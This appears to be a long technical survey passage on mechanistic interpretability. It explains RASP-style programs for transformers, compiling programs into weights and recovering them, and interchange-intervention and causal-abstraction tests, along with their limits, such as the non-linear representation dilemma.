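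Researchers also use C-RASP to predict whether a model trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) summarises evidence that the tasks on which transformers generalise to longer inputs can be programmed in C-RASP with position operations, while transformers fail in experiments on tasks provably outside that class. One such task is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A proof also shows that transformers generalise on tasks inside the class, but it assumes an idealised form of learning. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), which extends the approach to a larger language called C\*-RASP, describes this as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converges on one algorithm. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that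 a real model, which comes from a single finite training run, will generalise.

### Why an existence theorem is not an explanation

On a finite domain, a formula trivially exists. Of the 62 strings of one to five letters made from a and b, 27 have more a's than b's. A formula that lists those 27 agrees with ¬M i. b(i) on the whole domain, but it would be useless as an explanation.

The formulas obtained from the theorems are usually long as well. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof simulates the transformer component by component, with no step that shortens the resulting sentence. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues observe in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) that theoretical translations usually create a separate formula for each dimension of the residual stream, and a single dimension generally has no readable meaning. Yang and colleagues can rewrite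 any B-RASP program so that attention scores depend only on the position being read, but the new program may be exponentially larger.

A short formula may still not be the one the model uses, since the theorems only require the formula to give the same answers as the model. Training may also not find a short program even if one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) predicts that large, randomly initialised transformers will mix many computations chaotically, at least until one of them proves worth improving.

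Even with the right formula, some questions about it can remain unanswered. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic with majority, whether some string makes it true, even if the sentences use only two variables. So no algorithm can always tell whether two such sentences agree on every string. With a limit on string length, the question becomes decidable, because a computer can in principle try all the strings.

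### Compiling programs into weights

The easiest way to have both a program and a matching transformer is to start with the program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns readable programs into the weights of a standard decoder-only transformer. The example programs include ones that count token frequencies, sort, and check parentheses. Because researchers know the program in advance, they can test whether an interpretability method recovers the right structure from the model.

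A method that works on a compiled model may fail on a trained one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that Tracr's models use only hard attention, often have more layers than they need, and have much larger embeddings than usual. One remedy is to train a new transformer to preserve the compiled model's computation with weights more like an ordinary model's. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* for 30 further combinations of model and task and kept the eight that passed their reconstruction check. They still rely on such models because they know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit from a real-world transformer.

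### Training models that convert to programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restrict the architecture before training so that the finished model can be converted into Python. Each component of a Transformer Program writes its result to a separate named variable, which holds either a category or a number, instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. One type of attention head copies a value from a single position and another adds up values from all matching positions, while the MLPs act as lookup tables. During training, a head can use a weighted mixture of possible input variables. Gradually lowering a setting called the temperature sharpens the mixture until the head can choose just one.

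Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested the method in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* by training 2,160 models on nine small tasks. The models had one to four layers, with 2 to 16 heads and 2 to 8 MLPs in each layer. Earlier studies had scored each output token separately, but Lee and colleagues also scored whole answers. The best baseline model for ranking values by frequency got 82.9% of tokens right but 16.5% of whole answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

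In the histogram task, the model labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. One program answered every test in a random sample correctly, but a solver found that it failed on a list of seven 4s, answering 6 at every position. Its code counted the seven 4s correctly but could not output a number above 6, because no training example had required a 7. Lee and colleagues retrained five models with more large counts, then ran them on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. All five models got every list right, which proves that their outputs are correct on that domain.

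After changes to training, the best models for histogram, sorting and double histogram (how many distinct values share each value's frequency) made no errors within the domains checked, but the best models for the other six tasks still made some. Sharpening a model's mixtures into discrete choices can also destroy what it has learned. At one point during training, an addition model that still used mixtures answered 90.5% of problems correctly, but the program extracted from it at that point answered only 14.2% correctly. The Python code therefore translates the final discrete model, and may behave very differently from the model earlier in training.

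Reading the code was not always enough to understand it. Each frequency-ranking program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. Lee and colleagues traced individual mistakes through these programs but did not recover the complete ranking algorithm. In one mistake, the program counted the 4s correctly, but the weight it gave that count made it list 4 twice. The solver also slowed down quickly as inputs got longer. For double histogram, it took about 100 minutes on inputs of seven tokens, including a start marker, and had not finished after eight hours on inputs of eight. For that length, Lee and colleagues ran the program on every input instead of using the solver.

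### Recovering programs from weights

Neither route helps someone who already has an ordinary model. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another transformer to predict a RASP program from a model's weights. They trained it on about 533,000 randomly generated programs of 5 to 12 lines, each compiled into weights with Tracr. On 1,000 new examples, it reproduced 26% of the programs exactly and gave functionally equivalent versions of another 47%. Of all its outputs, 9% would not compile.

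Those results apply only to compiled weights, which are sparse and regular, unlike the dense weights that training produces. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it translated, and Thurnherr and Riesen say that ratio would have to fall sharply before the method could be used on large models. They also found that it could take a person some minutes to work out what even one of these short programs did.

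Huang and colleagues take transformers trained in the usual way and rewrite their weights in a dialect called D-RASP, which keeps the softmax that real attention uses. Where possible, D-RASP represents activations as amounts of each token or position rather than as unlabelled dimensions. If every normalisation step can be replaced by a fixed linear operation, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer.

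The exact program is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20,000 over four layers, and each head requires a line for every pair of variables it could compare. One such model, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by first removing groups of paths, keeping only those needed to preserve the model's answers. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library.

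The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which average the tokens seen so far, turn the averages directly into scores and apply softmax. If we ignore special tokens, the averages for abaab would be 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and the program would output a. The three-line program closely resembles the RASP-style program at the start of this section, except that the researchers recovered it from trained weights.

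They tested the method on small GPT-2-style models, mostly with one to four layers and 16 to 256 dimensions. They trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, then tested whether the models generalised to inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. At least some models generalised on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, and the method recovered programs from them. Some models also generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those. It failed on every task where no model generalised.

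Huang and colleagues interpret this last result as a finding about transformers, since models that don't generalise may have no short program to recover. That is plausible, but the method also failed five times on models that did generalise, so a failed attempt doesn't establish that no short program exists. For one bracket language, the method failed because the normalisation steps could not be made linear.

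The initial translation can be exact, but the short program counts as a success if it matches the original model on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs. Huang and colleagues also refit some MLPs and matrices to reproduce the model's outputs, so parts of the program may only imitate the original computation. In the sorting program, they found no library operation to replace an MLP and interpreted it from its behaviour on 12 sample inputs. Such a program is a precise hypothesis about the model, but it still has to be verified.

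None of these methods has produced a program for a whole language model. Huang and colleagues doubt that one is possible, because the training data are so varied, but they suggest a language model could contain readable programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying strings in which no token repeats finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs whatever followed it. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same, and have replaced some heads with programs in a model about the size of GPT-2.

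## Testing a claimed algorithm by changing internal values

To test whether a language model really follows a claimed algorithm, researchers can use interchange interventions, which swap an internal value between inputs. They proceed in four steps:

1. Write down the claimed algorithm and name its intermediate variables.
2. Map each variable to an internal state of the network, such as the output of one attention head at one token.
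3. Run the network on a source input and record that state. Then run it on a base input, replacing the state with the recorded one.
4. Make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

Suppose a network adds three digits, and someone claims that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the chosen activation encodes S, copying it from the source run into the base run makes the network compute 9 + 3, so the answer changes from 6 to 12.

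Plain ablation would show only that the network depends on the activation, which could be carrying S, c or something else. An interchange intervention can distinguish these possibilities if the tester chooses a suitable source input.

| What the replaced activation carries | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 12 | 13 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| b only | 9 | 10 |
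| c only | 9 | 12 |
| The final total | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

With (4, 5, 6), an answer of 9 refutes the claim about S but doesn't show which digit the activation carries. With (4, 6, 9), every row has a different answer.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to take replacement values from real inputs. The network produces those values in normal use, whereas it may never produce a zero or random noise. The replacement can still create an unnatural combination of values, because the rest of the network is processing a different input.

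### When an algorithm abstracts a network

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm abstracts a network if matching interventions have the same effects in both. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes this with two maps. The alignment map τ translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention i on the algorithm into one on the network. For every input x and every permitted i, the condition is

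τ(network's state on x after ω(i)) = algorithm's state on x after i

In the example, i sets S to 9 while the algorithm runs on (1, 2, 3), and ω(i) inserts the activation from (4, 5, 6).

Most experiments compare only the final outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as exact abstraction and any lower score as approximate abstraction. A perfect score on a sample of pairs doesn't show that the network and the algorithm would agree on the untested pairs.

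The score also needs a baseline. Two random inputs to the three-digit adder have the same S 6.7% of the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. An activation that the network ignores would therefore score 6.7%. It would score 50.5% if the test were for a carry from one column of digits, which is either 0 or 1. Mueller and colleagues warn that a careless choice of input pairs can leave out crucial cases.

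### Searching for a variable

Early users of these tests had to guess where a network might store each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess can cause a test to miss a causal structure that exists in the network. Guessing is especially hard when no single neuron holds the variable.

Suppose the adder stores S and c in two neurons, p = S + 2c and q = 2S − c, and its later layers compute (3p + q)/5, which equals S + c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives p = 9 and q = 3, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives p = 21 and q = 12. To pass the test for S, a swap must produce 12, the source's S plus the base's c. Swapping p alone produces 13.2, and swapping q alone produces 7.8, so neither neuron passes. But p + 2q equals 5S, and 2p − q equals 5c. If the tester takes p + 2q from the source and keeps 2p − q from the base, both neurons become 15 and the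 answer is 12.

Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the search starts with random directions at right angles to one another in the space of activations, then adjusts them so that swapping values along them changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* defines this swap as a distributed interchange intervention, which requires a reversible translation into the new coordinates. Ablating the neurons in the imaginary adder would show that both matter, but not that they jointly store S. Because the search is fitted to the algorithm's predictions, the tester has to evaluate its result on pairs not used in training.

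### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* converts a hypothesis into a list of replacements that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If an activation carries only S, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (3, 0, 7) should leave the answer at 6, because S is 3 for both inputs. An answer of 10 would mean that the activation also carries c. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from any input.

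Causal scrubbing preserves S and randomises the rest of the activation, whereas ablating the activation would erase S too. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether parentheses are balanced. But a vague hypothesis can pass too easily. If someone claims an activation depends on the whole input, the method allows no replacement from a different input, so the claim can't fail.

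### Different ablations, different circuits

Researchers who ablate components to test a circuit also have many versions to choose from. Miller and colleagues listed six choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024):

- the size of the parts, from whole MLPs to single neurons;
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or longer paths;
- the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, noise or an activation from another input;
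- whether to intervene at every token or only some;
- whether to damage a normal run or restore parts of a damaged one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

The earlier studies they compared all differed in at least one of these choices, so their faithfulness scores were not directly comparable.

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods under fixed conditions. It has four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each input comes with fixed partner inputs that supply the replacement activations. The choice of partner partly defines the task. For example, if the partner input has a random name in place of one of the original names, the circuit only has to account for why the model scores the right name above that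 random one.

For circuits, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the scores for the original input's answer and its partner's answer, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. An f of 1 means the circuit reproduces the network's difference in scores. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1. The best area is zero, and random circuits have an area of about 0.7.

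The results depended on the replacement values used to find the circuits. One method uses the network's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes, to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, this method scored 0.03 with activations from partner inputs, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with specially trained constants. The first version had an advantage because the evaluation also used partner inputs. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, the three scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. A slower method that measures each connection's effect exactly did well on GPT-2 Small, scoring 0.02, but poorly on Qwen-2.5, scoring 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method took so long to run that they had to use fewer examples. They add that effects measured separately may not predict what happens when many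 connections change together.

The benchmark also tests whether methods can find a named variable. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first computes the position of the right answer, then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has choices labeled A to D, and the source question has choices labeled P to S, the second of which is right. Copying the position from the source to the base should make the model answer B, while copying the letter should make it answer Q. On the easier science questions, distributed alignment search reached 88% accuracy for the position in the best layer of Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B.

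It did worse on the carry in two-digit addition. In one test, the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47, which has no carry from the units. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best layer in Llama reached 65%, and no method exceeded 44% in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues excluded problems that the models got wrong, so ordinary addition mistakes don't explain the low scores. The models may not carry in the proposed way, or the search may have missed the carry because it examined only a few token positions.

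Distributed alignment search was the best method overall for finding variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions later made substantial gains. But a more flexible map may itself compute part of the algorithm, and the test is provably trivial when the map is unrestricted.

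### Matching every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) requires every step of an explanation to approximate the corresponding step in the network, because an explanation can reach the right answer by the wrong steps. The paper adapts this requirement from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs using simplified versions of their states.

The network N and the explanation H are divided into the same number of steps. The function αᵢ translates the network's activations after step i into the explanation's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. In the table below, N≤ᵢ means the network's first i steps, N>ᵢ means the remaining steps, and Hᵢ is step i of the explanation. Each equation must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε, for inputs x drawn from a stated distribution.

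| Axiom | What the tester does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Runs both from the start and compares their states after step i | αᵢ(N≤ᵢ(x)) = H≤ᵢ(x) |
| 2. Component equivalence | Gives step i of the explanation the network's own previous state | αᵢ(N≤ᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(N≤ᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Lets the explanation do the first i steps and the network finish | N>ᵢ(γᵢ(H≤ᵢ(x))) = N(x) |
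| 4. Component replaceability | Lets the explanation do only step i | N>ᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(N≤ᵢ₋₁(x))))) = N(x) |

Axioms 1 and 3 are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If every step satisfies axiom 2 with an error of 1%, the combined error of the first i steps is only guaranteed to be at most i%. After 100 steps, this bound reaches 100% and no longer rules out any error. For replaceability, even this weak guarantee requires extra assumptions.

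Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they trained to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each formula contains ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", over at most five true-or-false variables. The model must decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

The explanation has three steps. The first layer parses the formula into clauses, and its attention head combines the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons evaluate the formula, each responding to particular assignments out of the 32 possible. The model then answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

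Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron switches on if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other version uses a small decision tree for each neuron, so an assignment can also switch a neuron off. These are the measured errors:

| Axiom | Parsing | Evaluation, trees | Evaluation, simple | Final answer, trees | Final answer, simple |
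|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| 2. Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| 4. Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.43% |

Each figure is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so 0.004% means that the tests found no mismatch at all.

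The simple version predicts the model's answers better than the trees, with an error of 0.29% against 1.28%, but it describes the neurons much less accurately. A test of outputs alone would therefore have favoured the worse account of the internals. The evaluation step has high errors under axioms 1 and 2 partly because a mismatch on any of the 34 neurons counts as a failure. Even so, an explanation has to satisfy each axiom at every step, so the explanation's error under axiom 1 is 18.2% with the trees and 30.9% without them.

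These results also depend on how activations are translated into symbols and back. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as on if its activation exceeds 0.5, but when they write symbols back into the network, they set the activation of an "on" neuron to 2. Without this amplification, replacing the first two steps changes 24.9% of answers with the trees and 13.5% with the simple version. The real model probably adds up moderate activations from several neurons, which a list of yes-or-no values can't represent. For parsing, the error is near zero only if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. If the order has to match, the error is 84.9%.

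In a second case, the result depended heavily on the definition of a match. Nanda and colleagues explained a one-layer model that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. In their account, the model represents the numbers as sines and cosines, combines these with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the highest total. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error for the middle step was 100%. They acknowledge that the first definition limits what can be learned about the internals from axioms 1 and 2.

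The axioms can catch some errors that interchange interventions and causal scrubbing miss. Suppose a network computes 1/x at an intermediate step, but the explanation has x there. Each number determines the other, so every swap has the predicted effect. If α and γ must be linear, axiom 1 can detect the difference, because no linear function converts 1/x into x at more than two points. Without that restriction, α and γ can convert between 1/x and x, and the explanation passes.

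Two further axioms, which Palumbo and colleagues leave to future work, require a compiler that can turn the explanation back into a network. That network must have the same architecture as the original and, under the stricter axiom, the same weights.

### How much a score guarantees

Asiaee shows how the choice of interventions affects the test result, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In one layer, he kept the 256 of 512 units whose activations varied most, then compared the reduced network with the original while swapping values between images. The two networks agreed in an estimated 99.0% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

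Sampling adds uncertainty, and testers often make it worse by checking the score repeatedly and stopping when it looks good. Ordinary confidence intervals require testers to fix the number of tests in advance. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often testers check the score. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, one kind of sequence needed 102 tests to certify that restoring the circuit's activations recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average, while a more conservative kind needed 1,875.

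A tester may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. This would bias the average, but Asiaee corrects it by weighting each result by the swap's intended probability divided by the probability the tester used. The corrected score still applies only to the stated distributions of inputs and swaps. Asiaee also says that the method aims to estimate this score accurately, not to establish that the proposed algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

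Even a precisely measured average can hide a consistent exception. Suppose the three-digit adder stores S for most inputs but handles 9 + 9 separately, by memorisation. If every swap with 9 + 9 in the base or the source failed, the adder would still score 98% on random pairs. Scoring each value of S separately would reveal the exception, because only 9 + 9 gives S = 18.

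## Why different algorithms can pass the same test

A network can pass every interchange intervention for an algorithm that it doesn't follow, if the alignment map performs part of the algorithm's computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. The task is to check whether the first two of four bits match and whether the last two match, and the answer is yes if the two checks agree.

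The claimed algorithm stores both results, P for the first pair and Q for the second, and compares them at the end. The actual system stores P and the final answer R, then copies R to the output. It doesn't store Q, but a tester can calculate Q from P and R, because Q is yes exactly when P and R agree.

Suppose the tester uses that formula as the alignment map. On the base input 1100, both pairs match, so P, Q and R are all yes. On the source input 1101, Q is no. To swap Q into the base run, the tester keeps P at yes, sets Q to no and converts P and Q back into the system's own variables, which makes R no. The system copies R and answers no, as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap works too. But the comparison of P and Q takes place in the map, during the conversion back to R, and the system then only copies the result.

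Geiger and colleagues treat this as a legitimate translation between two descriptions, because both descriptions give the same results under all matching interventions. A tester who wanted to know when the system makes its last comparison would still get the wrong answer.

### A map from any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any algorithm can pass this test on almost any network. Under five assumptions, there is a map between the two that makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. The map has to be reversible and treat each layer separately, but it can otherwise be as complex as necessary.

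| Assumption | What it requires | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of text, since a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of each length |
| Injective layers | No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | Almost surely true of randomly initialised transformers, if we ignore rounding |
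| Surjective outputs | In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make it the clear winner | Can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice |
| Matching order | Each variable can have its own neuron, in the order the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in every layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| Solved task | The network gives the right answer on every input | Testers usually choose tasks the model does well, though seldom perfectly |

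The three-digit adder can illustrate the proof. Someone makes the odd claim that the adder first computes D = a − c and then returns D + b + 2c. That equals a + b + c, so the algorithm is correct, but no sensible designer would choose it. On the base input (1, 2, 3), D is −2 and the answer is 6. On the source (9, 5, 2), D is 7, so swapping D into the base run should give 7 + 2 + 6 = 15. The proof builds a map that produces this result:

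1. Give every activation that occurs in normal use a new set of coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input. For (1, 2, 3), every coordinate could hold the code 123.
2. Let one coordinate stand for D. This is allowed because anyone who knows the code can recover the digits and subtract.
3. Swap that coordinate. It now holds 952 while the others still hold 123, a mixture that no input produces.
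4. Convert the mixture back into an activation. Because it never occurs in normal use, the proof can choose any unused activation for it. The codes 952 and 123 contain everything needed to work out that the algorithm's answer is 15, so the proof picks an activation from which the network outputs 15, such as a slightly altered version of the one for (5, 5, 5).
5. Do the same for every other mixture, using a different activation each time so that the map stays reversible. There are always enough, because a small enough change to an activation leaves the answer alone.

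For an algorithm with several variables, the proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry earlier values forward.

The map does the computing in step 4. It works out D, performs the rest of the odd algorithm and looks up an activation that produces the right result. The network only turns that activation into 15, as it would for 5 + 5 + 5. The example shows why the proof needs surjective outputs. Swapping D from (9, 0, 0) into (0, 9, 9) should give 36, which is more than any three digits can add up to, so the adder must have some activation that makes it output 36.

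Such a map is in effect an enormous lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. It also relies on real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer has. So the theorem shows that a map's existence alone isn't evidence, but it doesn't show that ordinary training could find a misleading map.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and measured how well they worked on held-out inputs. Their main task is the one from the four-bit example, with lists of four numbers in place of bits. They used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. After training, the network answered over 99% of cases correctly.

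The experiments compared three kinds of map. The simplest assigns variables to groups of existing neurons. Linear maps use combinations of neurons, as distributed alignment search does. Non-linear maps, the most flexible kind, are invertible neural networks. For the algorithm that stores both comparisons, the accuracy of linear maps dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer holds the two results there in usable form. But with non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

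They then applied the maps to untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a task where guessing would score about 50%. This was the best of five runs with different random seeds.

For one algorithm, which stores a complete copy of the first list of numbers, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with identical activations among 1.28 million, so a failure of injectivity probably wasn't the cause. When they trained the non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99% of them, but with the full 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55%. They conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

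The experiments on language models used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name, its indirect object. For example, the right completion of "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". The claimed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

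Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached 100% accuracy on the interventions. The fully trained 31-million and 70-million models scored lower, perhaps because their activations had become so similar that inputs were hard to distinguish. These results fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but the same mechanism could explain them. A random network can preserve enough information about its input for a map to use, and the map only has to push the model towards one of two names.

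In the 410-million-parameter model, simpler maps could achieve a good score as training went on. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. A high score from the eight-layer map is therefore almost no evidence that the model has learned the algorithm, whereas a high score from a linear map at least distinguishes the trained model from the randomly initialized one.

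### Many explanations of one small network

Ambiguity can also arise without complex maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria pick out just one explanation in networks small enough to search through all the candidates. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations.

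Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. In one of two searches, they started from circuits. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and kept the 85 that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, requiring the gates to be consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

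A single neuron can fit more than one logic gate. Suppose its activation is the sum of two input bits, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these readings, but in these networks many combinations of readings often remained possible.

Méloux and colleagues started instead from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate gates. They required each mapping from gates to neurons to have perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Even after discarding any that a broader mapping already covered, they found 159, including some for each algorithm.

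Among networks in which the search found any explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits.

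Some of these explanations may differ in ways that hardly matter. A circuit had to have zero error but did not have to be minimal, so two circuits could count as different only because one included a redundant connection. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two parts of a network as two incompatible explanations. Neither point explains the finding that different algorithms passed a perfect interchange test in the same network, and that finding did not depend on an elaborate map between algorithm and network.

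It is harder to say how many valid explanations a language model has. When one network was trained to compute more logic gates at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell, which suggests that a network with more to compute allows fewer alternatives. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

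### Rocks, walls and computation

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system implements a computation. An early account held that it does if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the steps match. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on this account, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose the automaton must go from state A to B and back to A. A rock is in a slightly different physical state each second, so if we label its states in the first and third seconds "A" and its state in the second "B", the rock has followed the rules. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program's structure.

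David Chalmers replied that a mapping of what happened isn't enough. The system must also behave correctly in situations that did not occur, and have the right internal organisation. In his proposal, as Geiger and colleagues summarise it, the state of a computation is a list of values instead of a single label. To implement the computation, a physical system must divide into suitable parts that affect one another as the computation's rules require. Putnam's labels for the rock don't specify what would have followed if its state in the second second had been different.

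In the network theorem, as in the rock argument, someone chooses the labels after seeing the states. Grouping two unrelated states of a rock under "A" is much like choosing an unused activation for each mixture of codes because it happens to give the answer the algorithm needs. But the theorem is harder to dismiss than the rock argument, because interchange interventions create situations that did not occur, and the network behaves correctly in them. The network also seems to have the parts Chalmers asks for, since each variable has its own coordinate.

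Those coordinates aren't really separate, because in the adder each one encodes all three digits. They exist because the map created them. Chalmers's reply therefore blocks the theorem only with a further rule about what counts as a part, and Geiger and colleagues discuss which mappings to allow. One strict rule, called constructive abstraction, requires each of the algorithm's variables to correspond to its own group of the network's existing variables, with no overlap between groups. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a rule like this adds something because agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. The rule would exclude the map for the odd adder, but Méloux and colleagues searched only groups of real neurons and still found two algorithms in one network.

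### Limiting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear maps, and one of their experiments gives good evidence that the restriction can help. They trained a network on three pairs of inputs to answer yes if pairs 1 and 2 each contain matching inputs, or if pairs 2 and 3 do. One algorithm checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match, checks whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and combines the two results with "or". Another checks whether pair 2 matches, checks whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, and combines the two results with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer.

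In this experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the variables of one algorithm in particular neurons, so they knew the right explanation. With linear maps, that algorithm scored about 100% and a second algorithm scored about 75%. In a network trained on the second algorithm instead, the second scored about 100% and the first about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks, so the scores did not show which one the researchers had built in.

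Linear maps can still miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and there is growing evidence of other non-linear representations. If a linear search fails, the variable may be absent or the map may be too simple to find it. More complex maps would fix this, but a successful search would then be nearly meaningless. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

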